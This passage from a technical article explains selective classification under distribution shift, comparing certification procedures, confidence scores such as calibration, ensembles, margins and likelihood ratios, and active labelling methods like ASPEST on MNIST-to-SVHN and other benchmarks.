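- The user has divided all possible inputs into K groups, called cells, before seeing the data, and the density ratio is constant within each cell.
- Every cell contains a minimum share of the source data.
- The list of thresholds is also fixed in advance, and each threshold accepts or rejects whole cells.

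The procedure uses labelled source examples and unlabelled shifted inputs. It first estimates each cell's weight w by comparing how often source and shifted inputs fall into it. It then averages w · S · (L − α) over separate labelled source examples, where L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This average is negative exactly when the error rate on the answered shifted data is below α. In the photograph example it is (110 − 0.1 × 1,000) / 1,000 = +0.01, so the threshold fails. A threshold passes only if the upper confidence bound on the average is below zero by a margin that allows for errors in the estimated weights.

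The coverage test is easier because it needs neither labels nor weights. It counts how many shifted inputs the classifier would answer. If several thresholds pass both tests, the procedure returns the one with the highest guaranteed coverage.

The procedure needs more data as the coverage floor approaches the most coverage the classifier can reach at the permitted error. Liu and colleagues prove that halving this gap roughly quadruples the number of labelled examples needed, and their simulations match this result. They also prove that knowing only the limit B isn't enough for a general guarantee at any sample size, so they need the cells.

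They ran the procedure at least 1,000 times on each of 1,024 combinations of settings in artificial data. It certified thresholds in 583 combinations with the true weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. It never certified a threshold that broke either requirement. A simpler method that used the estimated error rate without a safety margin certified thresholds in all 1,024 combinations, but in 662 of them its failure rate was significantly above the permitted 5%.

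The safety margins require a lot of data. In one setting, the version with true weights certified a threshold every time once it had 16,384 examples, while the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. The two versions also differ in other ways, so estimating the weights doesn't account for all of the 64-fold difference. Using more cells increases the amount of data needed. With about a million examples, the procedure certified a threshold every time with 4 cells, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16.

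Liu and colleagues also tested the procedure on real text. The source questions came from SQuAD, which covers Wikipedia articles, and the shifted questions came from NewsQA, which covers news stories. They allowed 10% error and required at least 60% coverage. The procedure refused to approve a threshold in all 2,000 runs, half with Llama-3-8B and half with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Refusing was right, because the evaluation labels later showed that the models could answer only about 5% and 21% of the questions, respectively, at 90% accuracy. The method without safety margins approved a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of its runs, with an actual error rate of 27.8%.

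A procedure that always refused would have the same perfect record on these questions. So far, the only evidence that this procedure doesn't always refuse comes from artificial data.

### What the procedure should return for house numbers

The density ratio stays below B only if anything common in the shifted data also occurs reasonably often in the source data. If a kind of image makes up 10% of the shifted data and B is 20, it must make up at least 0.5% of the source data.

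MNIST and SVHN overlap too little for reweighting, even with MNIST converted to colour. A 32-by-32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, but if the three colour channels are copies of one grey channel, only 1,024 of them can vary independently. A photograph with any real colour in it therefore has probability zero in the source data, and its density ratio is infinite. Turning the photographs grey would remove that difference, but only the MNIST digits would have blank margins. A simple rule that checks the margin could separate the two collections almost perfectly, so hardly any handwritten digits would be similar enough to the photographs to receive extra weight.

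Liu and colleagues work out how much missing overlap forces a refusal. Let q be the share of the shifted data that never occurs in the source data. A procedure with a valid guarantee has to refuse, except with probability δ, if

q > 1 − (1 − α) · β

With a permitted error of 10% and a coverage floor of 50%, at most 55% of the target images can lack a counterpart in the source data. If 99% of SVHN has no counterpart in MNIST, any floor above 1.1% forces a refusal at the same permitted error, because labelled source examples can't be used to check whether the classifier is right on the unfamiliar images.

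So the procedure should refuse on SVHN and leave every image to people, which is also the right decision for this classifier. With softmax response, the classifier can answer only 0.08% of the images at 90% accuracy, so a certificate for any useful floor would be false. Refusing outright gives reviewers only eight more images in 10,000 than the best possible threshold would.

However, a classifier that read every house number perfectly would get the same refusal if its only labelled examples were handwritten digits. The refusal results from the lack of overlap between the digits and the photographs, so it is not evidence of how accurate the classifier is on the photographs. With a better classifier, abstaining on everything could waste a great deal of human work.

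Whether the procedure refuses depends on the cells. If some cells contain only photographs, they have no source examples, which breaks one of the assumptions. If run anyway, the procedure would refuse, because the handwritten digits would get weights close to zero and their average could never be clearly negative.

But a user might define the cells by confidence score alone, for example one cell for images that score above 0.99. Each cell could then contain both handwriting and photographs, and the ratios would look moderate. The labelled examples in those cells would all be MNIST digits, nearly all of them classified correctly. With enough of them, the procedure could certify a threshold at which most answers on SVHN are wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and demonstrate it on artificial data. When the density ratio varied within cells in a way linked to the errors, the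 procedure certified thresholds that broke the requirements, and nothing in its output revealed the problem.

Abstention is therefore a safe default on SVHN only if somebody recognises that the calibration sample doesn't cover house numbers. After that, collecting more handwritten digits or unlabelled photographs won't change the refusal. When a coverage floor is out of reach, Liu and colleagues recommend a more capable model or a lower floor, and on SVHN the floor would have to drop to 0.08%.

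## The case for a better confidence score

On milder shifts than MNIST to SVHN, abstaining sends people many inputs that the classifier got right. In Chen and colleagues' CINIC-10 test, the network classified 7,105 of every 10,000 photographs correctly. With softmax response and a 90% accuracy target, it could answer 5,743, about 5,169 of them correctly. The other 1,936 photographs it had classified correctly went to people because the confidence score ranked them among too many mistakes.

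A score that ranked those answers higher would recover some of the lost coverage without a new classifier or labels from the shifted data. The question is which changes to a score improve its ranking.

### Why calibration alone rarely helps

The obvious way to improve a confidence score is to calibrate it, so that it matches how often the classifier is right. If a score is calibrated, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Networks' scores are often too high, and calibration corrects them with a function fitted to labelled examples. Many of these functions are monotone, so they never reverse the order of two scores.

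Suppose a classifier answers five inputs and gets three right, for an accuracy of 60%, but its confidence scores average 0.93. Raising every score to the eighth power lowers the average to 0.61.

| Answer | Original score | Rescaled score | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.99 | 0.92 | 20% | 1/1 = 100% |
| wrong | 0.97 | 0.78 | 40% | 1/2 = 50% |
| right | 0.95 | 0.66 | 60% | 2/3 = 67% |
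| right | 0.90 | 0.43 | 80% | 3/4 = 75% |
| wrong | 0.85 | 0.27 | 100% | 3/5 = 60% |

The last two columns are the same for both scores because both rank the answers in the same order. Coverage at 90% accuracy is 20% with either score, and only the threshold changes, from 0.99 to 0.92. A score that ranked the three right answers first would raise coverage to 60%.

Calibration can raise accuracy at a fixed threshold, but raising the threshold on the original score can have the same effect. At a threshold of 0.90, the classifier answers four inputs at 75% accuracy with the original score, and only the first, at 100%, with the rescaled score. With the original score and a threshold of 0.99, it would also answer only the first.

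Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. A score of 0.6 for all five inputs would be perfectly calibrated, since three of the five answers are right, but it wouldn't help identify those three. Histogram binning, a common calibration method, creates ties by replacing all scores in an interval with a single value. If the top three inputs in the table shared a bin, the classifier would have to answer all three or none, and coverage at 90% accuracy would fall from 20% to zero. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for selective classification because of these ties.

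### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most widely used calibration method, and it isn't quite monotone. It divides all of a network's raw outputs by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Let gap_j be how far the raw output for class j lies below the highest one. Then

softmax response at temperature T = 1 / (1 + sum over the other classes j of exp(−gap_j / T))

The class with the highest output stays the same, so the classifier's answers don't change. With two classes there is only one gap, and the order of the inputs can't change either. With three or more classes it can, as an example from Rabanser and Papernot shows:

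| Raw outputs | Gaps | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 1 and 1 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.1 and 3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The second input has a very close runner-up, which matters most at low temperatures. At higher temperatures, its distant third class matters more, and its confidence score becomes higher than the first input's.

Changing the temperature swaps the order of two inputs whenever their scores cross between the old temperature and the new one. How often that happens depends on the data. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are extremely rare because the scores of two inputs are equal only at isolated temperatures, but the order stays reversed after the scores cross.

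In their experiments it made little difference. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and three network designs of increasing size. For each design they compared four options:

- ordinary softmax response
- softmax response after temperature scaling
- self-adaptive training, which adds an "abstain" class and adjusts the labels of uncertain examples during training
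- a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks

Temperature scaling improved calibration for every design but left the gap between the actual and ideal curves almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training narrowed the gap slightly. Ensembles narrowed it most, but the ensemble of the smallest networks still had an average gap of 6.5 percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot found the same contrast between temperature scaling and ensembles when they tested Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions.

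To look for information about mistakes that softmax response misses, they also trained a second, small network to predict from the classifier's internal features whether the classifier's answer was wrong. On CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs, this network's advantage over softmax response grew as the classifier trained. With ensembles, the advantage barely grew. The results support the idea that a better score could find more of the right answers, although all the tests used unshifted data.

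### Deep ensembles

For M networks, where p_m(k, x) is the probability that network m gives class k, the ensemble's score is

ensemble score(x) = the largest value, over all classes k, of (p_1(k, x) + … + p_M(k, x)) / M

Suppose five networks classify two photographs, each with 95% confidence. If all five answer 7 for the first photograph, the ensemble's score is 95%. If three answer 7 and two answer 1 for the second, the score is about 57%. A single network would give both photographs a score of 95%. The method relies on separately trained networks agreeing more often on right answers than on wrong ones, since their different random starting points should lead them to different mistakes.

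An ensemble also changes the answers, so some of its extra coverage may come from higher accuracy rather than a better confidence score. Chen and colleagues' results for the three DomainNet shifts let us separate the two effects. The accuracy target is 80% for clip art and 70% for paintings and sketches. In each cell, the first number is for a single network and the second is for the ensemble, both without new labels.

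| Shifted data | Accuracy | Coverage at the target | Coverage limit | Ordering loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 33.37% → 37.12% | 21.50% → 26.15% | 41.71% → 46.40% | 20.21 → 20.25 |
| Paintings | 26.29% → 29.73% | 18.16% → 22.44% | 37.56% → 42.47% | 19.40 → 20.03 |
| Sketches | 15.99% → 19.15% | 7.16% → 9.90% | 22.84% → 27.36% | 15.68 → 17.46 |

The ensembles raised coverage by about three to five points, but ordering loss didn't shrink on any of the three shifts because the coverage limit rose by at least as much as coverage did. The ensembles also answered a larger share of the inputs they got right, for example 56% instead of 52% on clip art, but higher accuracy makes the target easier to meet even if the ranking is no better. These results are therefore better evidence for a more accurate classifier than for a better score.

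On SVHN, the ensemble barely raised coverage, perhaps because its five networks were copies of one network, trained further, and were too similar for their predictions to differ in useful ways. Five networks trained from scratch might do better, but they would need about five times as much computation as one.

### Margin scores

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, propose two scores that skip the softmax. Let z_1 and z_2 be the two highest raw outputs. The first score is

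confidence margin = z_1 − z_2

The second score, the geometric margin, divides each class's raw output by the length of that class's weight vector in the last layer, then subtracts the second-highest result from the highest. Each divided output is a distance to a boundary in the network's internal feature space. Both scores work with an already trained network and need no training data.

Multiplying all raw outputs by the same positive number can change how softmax response ranks inputs, but not how the margin ranks them. Liang and colleagues object that researchers could therefore make softmax response look better or worse by rescaling the outputs. They also prove that as the multiplier grows, which is the same as lowering the temperature, softmax response ends up ranking inputs by their confidence margin, since the runner-up becomes the only competing class that counts.

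Liang and colleagues illustrate the difference between softmax response and the margin with four overlapping clusters of points in a plane, one per class. At 80% coverage, softmax response mainly rejects points near the centre, where all four classes are plausible. The margin rejects points close to any boundary between classes. A small shift pushes some points just over a boundary, so these mistakes have small margins and the classifier abstains on them. The margin still gave the better ranking after they moved each coordinate by up to 0.5, but after moves of up to 2 it lost its advantage at high coverage.

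This illustration somewhat favors the margin over softmax probabilities. For these clusters, multiplying the raw outputs by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, would make the softmax probabilities exactly right on unshifted points, and no other score could then rank those points better on average. Liang and colleagues tried multipliers only from 0.1 to 4.

They dismiss large moves because nobody would deploy such a poor classifier, and they recommend improving the classifier first. The digit classifier on SVHN is an example of such a case.

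Their tests on real data used corrupted ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, wildlife photographs from new locations, and Amazon reviews by new users. They compared the margins with several versions of softmax response and with scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Each test set mixed source and shifted data.

Their most striking result came from adding images that belonged to none of ImageNet's classes. With the two margins and a nearest-neighbour score, the error rate fell steadily as the classifier answered fewer images. With the other scores, it rose again at very low coverage, almost to the error rate on the full set. This is the same kind of failure as on SVHN, where mistakes near the top of the ranking make a strict accuracy target almost impossible to meet. Adding these images isn't covariate shift, however, because every answer to them is wrong.

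### Likelihood-ratio scores

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the best possible ranking and then try to approximate it. Let p_c(x) be how common input x is among the inputs the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) how common it is among those it gets wrong. The best score is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses, which here are that an answer is right and that it is wrong. By the lemma, among all rules that accept a given share of the right answers, the rule that accepts the inputs with the highest likelihood ratios lets through the fewest wrong ones.

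To see why, suppose a different rule accepts the same share of the right answers. It must reject some inputs with ratios above the threshold and accept others with ratios below it. The two groups contain equal shares of the right answers, but the low-ratio group contains more of the wrong ones, so the swap adds mistakes.

With r(x) as the chance that the classifier is right on x, and A as its overall accuracy,

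p_c(x) / p_w(x) = r(x) / (1 − r(x)) · (1 − A) / A

The last factor is the same for every input, so ranking by the likelihood ratio means ranking by the chance of being right. The lemma therefore confirms the ideal order but doesn't show how to find it. Softmax response gives this order if it equals r(x) on every input, which is much more than ordinary calibration requires. The margin gives approximately the same order if, in addition, the classes below the top two have negligible probabilities.

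Covariate shift leaves r(x) unchanged because the frequency of x in the shifted data is a factor in both p_c and p_w and cancels out. The right order for the source data is therefore also right for the shifted data. But this shared order only helps where the source data contains similar inputs from which to estimate the ratio.

Heng and Soh estimate it from distances between the network's internal features. Their first score uses the distances u_i from x to its k nearest correctly classified training examples and v_i to its k nearest misclassified ones, with k between 25 and 50:

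Δ-KNN(x) = average of log v_i − average of log u_i

An input twice as far from the misclassified examples as from the correct ones scores log 2, or 0.69. If the distances are swapped, it scores −0.69.

The second score, Δ-MDS, uses class averages instead of individual neighbours. It is the squared distance from an input to the nearest class average of the misclassified examples, minus the squared distance to the nearest class average of the correctly classified ones. Both distances account for how much the features vary in each direction. Δ-MDS ranks inputs ideally if the features of each group form bell-shaped clusters. Δ-KNN doesn't require that shape, but it reaches the ideal ranking only with unlimited data.

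Heng and Soh got their best results by adding a multiple of the margin or softmax response to one of these scores. They tested the image classifiers CLIP and EVA, which were trained on large collections, and the older ResNet-50, which was trained only on ImageNet. The shifted data included sketches, heavily damaged photographs and newly collected test images. They also tested CLIP on artistic renditions, unusually hard photographs and household objects in odd positions. They used Amazon reviews for text.

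They measured how much of the difference between a random and a perfect ranking remained, averaged over all levels of coverage. A score of 0 means a perfect ranking, and 1 means a random one.

| Classifier and test data | Softmax response | Confidence margin | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, average of seven image tests | 0.387 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| EVA, average of four image tests | 0.264 | 0.172 | 0.157 |
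| ResNet-50, average of four image tests | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.195 |
| ResNet-50, sketches only | 0.196 | 0.225 | 0.215 |
| Amazon reviews by new users | 0.401 | 0.410 | 0.387 |

The margin, the simplest of the new scores, accounts for most of the improvement on CLIP and EVA, and likelihood ratios add a little more. On ResNet-50, all the differences are small, and on sketches softmax response beats all the other scores.

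CLIP's gain is already large on unshifted ImageNet, where softmax response scored 0.542 and the margin 0.246, so distribution shift isn't the main cause. CLIP's raw outputs measure how similar an image is to a written description of each class, and softmax response may rank them badly at the scale Heng and Soh used.

The mixed test sets are a further problem. Suppose half the inputs are source data with 90% accuracy and half are shifted data with 30%. A score that only separates the two halves gives 50% coverage at 90% accuracy, but all of it is on source data, so the score would not help a system that receives only shifted data. Like Liang and colleagues, Heng and Soh tested on such mixtures, so their averages may overstate how well the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones within the shifted half.

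Distance from the training data is a poor guide to mistakes when used alone. On ResNet-50, a standard distance score that doesn't treat misclassified training examples separately got 1.19 on sketches and 1.23 on damaged photographs, both worse than random. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, also found that distance didn't help. With unshifted CIFAR-10 photographs, a 5% permitted error rate and 1,000 calibration images, a score based on how evenly the softmax probabilities were spread gave 84.82% coverage. Combining it with softmax response and distance to correctly classified examples gave 80.61%. These results come from a single training run, and the distance score, unlike Heng and Soh's, didn't use misclassified examples.

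Likelihood-ratio scores need no labels from the shifted data, but they need labelled source data and access to the network's features. A hospital that bought its classifier may have neither. The source dataset can be small, however. On unshifted ImageNet, the combination of Δ-KNN and the margin scored 0.187 with all the training images and 0.229 with 1% of them. With 0.1%, or about one image per class, it scored 0.245, no better than the margin alone.

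### How much a better ranking could recover

Heng and Soh's averages don't translate into coverage at a fixed accuracy target, but we can work out how well a score has to separate right answers from wrong ones. For accuracy A and accuracy target a, a threshold meets the target only if

share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted ≥ a / (1 − a) · (1 − A) / A

The next table gives this minimum ratio for Chen and colleagues' eight shifts. It also shows the coverage each classifier lost with softmax response and how much of that loss was due to ordering.

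| Shift | Coverage lost (points) | Part due to ordering | Minimum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Review | 73.21 | 68% | 2.5 |
| Otto | 37.10 | 53% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 42.57 | 51% | 3.7 |
| FMoW | 67.61 | 32% | 3.8 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 99.92 | 27% | 27.5 |
| DomainNet, photographs to clip art | 78.50 | 26% | 8.0 |
| DomainNet, photographs to paintings | 81.84 | 24% | 6.5 |
| DomainNet, photographs to sketches | 92.84 | 17% | 12.3 |

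SVHN is a bad case for this approach. A perfect confidence score would raise coverage from 0.08% to 27.42%, but people would still have to review the other 72.58% of images. Even half that coverage would be hard to reach. In every 10,000 images, the classifier gets 2,468 right and 7,532 wrong. To answer half of the images it gets right and still meet the accuracy target, it could answer at most 137 of those it gets wrong, or 1.8%.

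Heng and Soh's method would have few mistakes to work from on MNIST. The network misclassified only 60 of the 10,000 test images, about six per digit, and probably an even smaller share of its training images. Those mistakes are all handwritten digits, so they give little indication of which photographs the network misclassifies. Neither Heng and Soh nor Liang and colleagues tested their scores on SVHN.

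Amazon Review seems to offer the most room for improvement, since ordering accounts for two-thirds of the lost coverage. But on that dataset, with a different text classifier, Heng and Soh's best score barely improved on softmax response. This may be partly because four-star and five-star reviews can read alike. When they do, no score can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and the coverage limit can't be reached.

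The case for a better score is strongest on shifts like CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, because the classifier is still right about 71% of the time, the correct labels are mostly clear, and many of the new photographs resemble the old ones. A perfect ranking would raise coverage from 57.43% to 78.94% and halve the number of photographs that people have to check. A real score would recover only part of that gain. Which score would recover the most is hard to predict, because the margin beat softmax response in most of Heng and Soh's image tests but lost to it on sketches with ResNet-50 and on the reviews. Finding the best score for a particular shift takes some labelled examples from the shifted data.

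## The case for labelling some of the shifted data first

If people have to label some shifted inputs to choose a confidence score, they can also use those labels to retrain the classifier. On SVHN, labels would be plentiful, because at 0.08% coverage people read 9,992 of every 10,000 house numbers. A classifier that only abstains does not improve as those labels accumulate.

The argument for labelling first is that people will have to label some of the shifted data anyway, so their first few hundred labels should be used to improve the model. Higher accuracy raises the limit on coverage, while changing the threshold or confidence score does not. With a 90% accuracy target, each extra point of accuracy raises the limit by 1.11 points. Chen and colleagues used labels for 1,000 of SVHN's 26,032 test images (3.8%) and raised accuracy on the rest from 24.68% to 89.20%. The limit rose from 27.42%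 to 99.11%, and actual coverage rose from 0.08% to 98.70%.

This approach, called active selective prediction, borrows from active learning, in which the model's outputs determine which inputs people label next. Active learning normally aims only for accuracy, but here the retrained model's confidence score must also rank its right answers above its wrong ones. Retraining on a few labels can easily ruin that ranking.

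### The ASPEST procedure

Chen and colleagues' method, ASPEST, needs the source classifier, the source data and all the shifted inputs, which start out unlabelled. For SVHN and a labelling budget of M images, it works as follows:

1. Train five copies of the source classifier for another 1,000 steps on MNIST, as for the ensemble. Every 200 steps, run each copy on all the house numbers and add its class probabilities to a running average. Each of these snapshots of a copy is a checkpoint.
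2. For each house number, find the margin, which is the difference between the two highest averaged probabilities. Ask people to label the M/10 images with the smallest margins.
3. Discard the running average and start a new one. Train each copy on all the house numbers labelled so far, together with MNIST, and add a checkpoint every five passes.
4. Find the images whose highest averaged probability is at least 0.9 but less than 1. Pick up to 2,603 of them at random, a tenth of the test set. Train each copy to reproduce the averaged probabilities on these images, again together with MNIST, and keep adding checkpoints.
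5. Go back to step 2 until there have been ten rounds.

The last running average provides both the answers and the confidence scores. If it already contains n checkpoints, a new one changes it to

new average = (n · old average + new probabilities) / (n + 1)

Small margins pick out images on which two digits compete. Suppose the average gives one photograph a 48% probability of being a 7 and 45% of being a 1. It gives another photograph 48% for a 7 and about 6% for each other digit. Their softmax responses are equal, but people label the first one, because its margin is 3 points and the other's is 42. (Liang and colleagues' confidence margin uses raw outputs, while this one uses probabilities.)

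The training in step 3 minimizes

average loss on labelled house numbers + λ · average loss on MNIST

where the loss for an image is −log of the probability that the network gives the correct digit, and λ is 1. Both terms are averages, so with a budget of 100, the ten house numbers labelled in the first round count as much as all of MNIST.

Step 4 is a form of self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The predictions serve as pseudo-labels, and ASPEST keeps them soft, meaning that it uses the full set of probabilities instead of just the most likely digit. If P_k is the averaged probability of digit k and f_k is the probability that one network gives it, the loss is

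sum over k of P_k · log(P_k / f_k)

This is zero when the network matches the average. Suppose the average gives 92% to a 7, but the photograph shows a 1. With a hard label of 7, the loss would keep falling as the network raised its probability of a 7 from 92% towards 100%, whereas the soft label penalizes anything above 92%. The network still gets the image wrong, but training doesn't push the mistake further up the ranking.

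### Higher accuracy with zero coverage

ASPEST needs these extra steps because simpler retraining can fail badly with few labels. Chen and colleagues also retrained a single network on 100 labelled house numbers, ten per round, and tried several methods of choosing them. The next table compares four of these methods with ASPEST at a 90% accuracy target. The last column is the paper's measure of how often the classifier is wrong with the highest possible confidence.

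| How the 100 images were chosen | Accuracy | Coverage limit | Actual coverage | Wrong at maximal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | 58.10% | 64.56% | 0.00% | 13.18% |
| Diversity (k-Center-Greedy) | 32.68% | 36.31% | 2.52% | 0.04% |
| Mixed method (BADGE) | 56.55% | 62.83% | 0.00% | 8.37% |
| Mixed method (CLUE) | 55.22% | 61.36% | 0.00% | 9.47% |
| ASPEST | 71.82% | 79.80% | 52.10% | 0.10% |

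Margin sampling more than doubled the network's accuracy, yet coverage fell from 0.08% to zero. The new labels raised the coverage limit by 37 percentage points, but the ordering loss offset the entire gain.

The trouble is at the very top of the ranking. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a computer rounds the softmax response to exactly 1 once the other nine digits together have a probability below about six in a hundred million. Many photographs then tie for the highest score, and no threshold can separate them. Chen and colleagues' definition leaves open whether 13.18% is a share of the network's errors or of all the images, but either share is enough to ruin coverage:

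- As a share of the errors, it means about 1,430 wrong answers tied for first place. Offsetting them at 90% accuracy takes about 12,900 right answers, or 86% of all the network's right answers, before it makes another mistake.
- As a share of all images, it means about 3,420 wrong answers tied for first place. The network doesn't have enough right answers to offset those, so coverage has to be zero.

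A network can fit a small set of labelled images perfectly. If training continues, the loss keeps falling as the network's raw outputs grow, and these outputs also grow on photographs it hasn't learned to classify. Chen and colleagues tracked a network's confidence over 200 passes through 100 labelled images and found that the median rose both on house numbers it classified correctly and on those it got wrong.

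Choosing uncertain images, which they blame for the problem, can't be its only cause, because a single network retrained on 100 randomly chosen images also had 0.00% coverage.

Choosing images for diversity avoids the overconfidence but lowers accuracy. K-Center-Greedy repeatedly picks the image whose features are furthest from those of the images already chosen. This favours unusual images, which may be why the network learned so little from them about ordinary house numbers. When the classifier had to answer at least 90% of the images, it got 58.03% of its answers right if the labelled images were chosen at random, but only 34.57% if they were chosen for diversity.

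Averaging over checkpoints makes ties at the top much rarer, because an average of 1 requires every checkpoint to give a probability of 1. Suppose five checkpoints assign probabilities of 0.60, 0.80, 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00 to a wrong answer, and 0.95, 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.00 to a right answer. The last checkpoint ranks the two equally, but their averages are 0.87 and 0.99.

### How much coverage each budget buys

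The next table shows coverage at 90% accuracy on SVHN for three labelling budgets. Every figure is a share of the images that people haven't labelled.

| Method | 100 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random labels | 0.00% | 51.46% | 75.57% |
| Single network, smallest margins | 0.00% | 63.60% | 82.19% |
| Ensemble, random labels | 24.71% | 68.98% | 83.67% |
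| Ensemble, smallest margins | 21.59% | 77.84% | 92.75% |
| ASPEST | 52.10% | 89.22% | 98.70% |

ASPEST performs best at every labelling budget, but ordinary retraining achieves most of the same gain once there are enough labels. With 1,000 randomly chosen images labelled, a single network gains about 75 points of coverage over the unadapted classifier, while ASPEST gains about 99. A team without the time to implement ASPEST could label 1,000 random house numbers, retrain in the usual way and let the classifier handle three-quarters of the remaining images.

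ASPEST's advantage is largest when labels are scarce. With 100 labels, it has more than twice the coverage of any other method that Chen and colleagues tried without domain adaptation. With 500 labels, it has more coverage than the ensemble trained on 1,000 randomly chosen images. Choosing images by margin doesn't help an ensemble with 100 labels, perhaps because the margins come from a model that still misclassifies most house numbers.

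At 1,000 labels, ranking hardly affects ASPEST's coverage any more. Its coverage is 98.70%, only 0.4 points below the limit with perfect ranking, because a classifier with 89.20% accuracy needs to drop very few images to reach 90%. The single network trained on small-margin images has 82.26% accuracy and a limit of 91.40%, and imperfect ranking still keeps its coverage about nine points below that limit.

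### Rounds, self-training and checkpoints

With a budget of 100, each round adds ten labels. Chen and colleagues list the accuracy after every round for one run. In that run, the first ten labels barely raised accuracy, from 24.67% to 24.91%. The next ten raised it to 37.75%, and after the tenth round it was 71.14%.

Spreading the labels over many rounds improves accuracy substantially. In a run with a budget of 500 labels, people labelled 50 images per round. After two rounds, or 100 labels, accuracy was 54.91%, which is 16 points lower than with 100 labels chosen ten at a time. Retraining the model gives a better estimate of which images are still difficult for it.

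To compare versions of ASPEST, Chen and colleagues use selective accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. With 100 labels on SVHN, the results were:

| Number of rounds | Ensemble, smallest margins | ASPEST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.85% | 62.53% |
| 2 | 75.25% | 75.08% |
| 5 | 78.41% | 81.57% |
| 10 | 78.59% | 88.84% |
| 20 | 76.84% | 91.26% |

With one round of labelling, ASPEST does worse than the simpler ensemble, even with 500 labels, where it scores 80.72% and the ensemble 82.74%. ASPEST is therefore a poor choice if people have to label everything in one sitting. The retraining is quick. A full run with 500 labels on SVHN took 24 minutes on Nvidia A100 processors, although the slowest dataset, FMoW, took 2 hours and 48 minutes. Real annotators would have to wait through ten pauses for retraining or do other work in between.

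Self-training contributes more than checkpoint averaging on SVHN. With 100 labels, the ensemble alone reaches 78.59%. Adding only checkpoint averaging gives 78.09%, adding only self-training gives 83.78%, and adding both gives 88.84%. On DomainNet's clip art with 500 labels, each adds about a point, and together they add almost three. The gain from self-training seems to build up over the rounds, since in a separate one-round test with 100 labels it raised the average selective accuracy on SVHN only from 66.75% to 67.37%.

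Other settings have smaller effects. Leaving out MNIST during retraining lowers the average from 88.84% to 84.48% with 100 labels but makes no real difference with 500. Lowering the cut-off for pseudo-labels from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers it by about five points with 100 labels and less than one with 500. We shouldn't read much into small differences at the lowest budget, though. The average there is 88.84% with five networks, 84.51% with six and 88.59% with eight, which looks more like chance than an effect of the number of networks. Chen and colleagues tuned the main settings on a different shift, from photographs to infographics, so they didn't pick them to suit SVHN.

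### Smaller gains on other shifts

SVHN is the most favourable of the eight shifts. The next table gives coverage at each shift's accuracy target, before adaptation and with 1,000 labels.

| Shift | Single network, no labels | Ensemble, no labels | Ensemble, random labels | ASPEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to SVHN | 0.08% | 0.12% | 83.67% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 57.43% | 56.64% | 58.72% | 63.34% |
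| FMoW | 32.39% | 37.58% | 51.57% | 59.86% |
| Amazon Review | 26.79% | 35.81% | 33.15% | 40.96% |
| DomainNet, clip art | 21.50% | 26.15% | 33.05% | 39.98% |
| DomainNet, paintings | 18.16% | 22.44% | 26.38% | 32.50% |
| DomainNet, sketches | 7.16% | 9.90% | 17.55% | 20.42% |
| Otto | 62.90% | 67.69% | 72.20% | 84.20% |

On CINIC-10, 1,000 labels and the whole ASPEST procedure add only six points. This classifier had already learned the same ten classes from 50,000 similar photographs, so another 1,000 may add little information. The digit classifier's training data contained no photographs, and its task is simple enough that 100 examples per digit help a lot.

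DomainNet has 345 classes, so 1,000 labels give about three per class. ASPEST still nearly doubles coverage on clip art and almost triples it on sketches, but people would have to handle most of the images on all three DomainNet shifts. The improvement on clip art comes almost entirely from higher accuracy. The coverage limit there rises by 18 points, from 41.71% to 59.70%, and actual coverage rises by about the same amount, so ordering loss stays at about 20 points. On Otto, ASPEST also improves the ranking, cutting ordering loss from 20 points to about 8.

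The results on Amazon reviews are the strongest evidence against labelling first. An ensemble that had seen no new labels answered 35.81% of the reviews at 80% accuracy, and one retrained on 1,000 random labels answered 33.15%. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs, but the labels didn't help. Chen and colleagues also tested a single network with seven ways of choosing 500 or 1,000 reviews to label, and in all 14 cases average coverage fell below the 26.79% that the network had before retraining.

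With 1,000 small-margin labels, a single network's accuracy on the reviews rose from 61.40% to 62.64%, but its coverage fell from 26.79% to 22.61%. The network had become worse at separating its correct ratings from its incorrect ones, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

### Domain adaptation with unlabelled images

Unlabelled house numbers can also help the network adapt. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network to produce similar internal features for source and shifted inputs, in the hope that what it learned from the source labels will carry over. In one such method, DANN, a second network learns to distinguish source from shifted inputs by their features, while the classifier learns features that make this difficult. CDAN also gives the second network the classifier's predictions.

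Chen and colleagues added both methods to their own and to the ensemble. These are the coverages at 90% accuracy on SVHN:

| Method | 100 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, smallest margins | 21.59% | 77.84% | 92.75% |
| Same, with DANN | 30.64% | 83.44% | 96.17% |
| Same, with CDAN | 22.44% | 81.84% | 96.07% |
| ASPEST | 52.10% | 89.22% | 98.70% |
| ASPEST with DANN | 37.90% | 91.61% | 99.39% |
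| ASPEST with CDAN | 30.97% | 91.39% | 99.50% |

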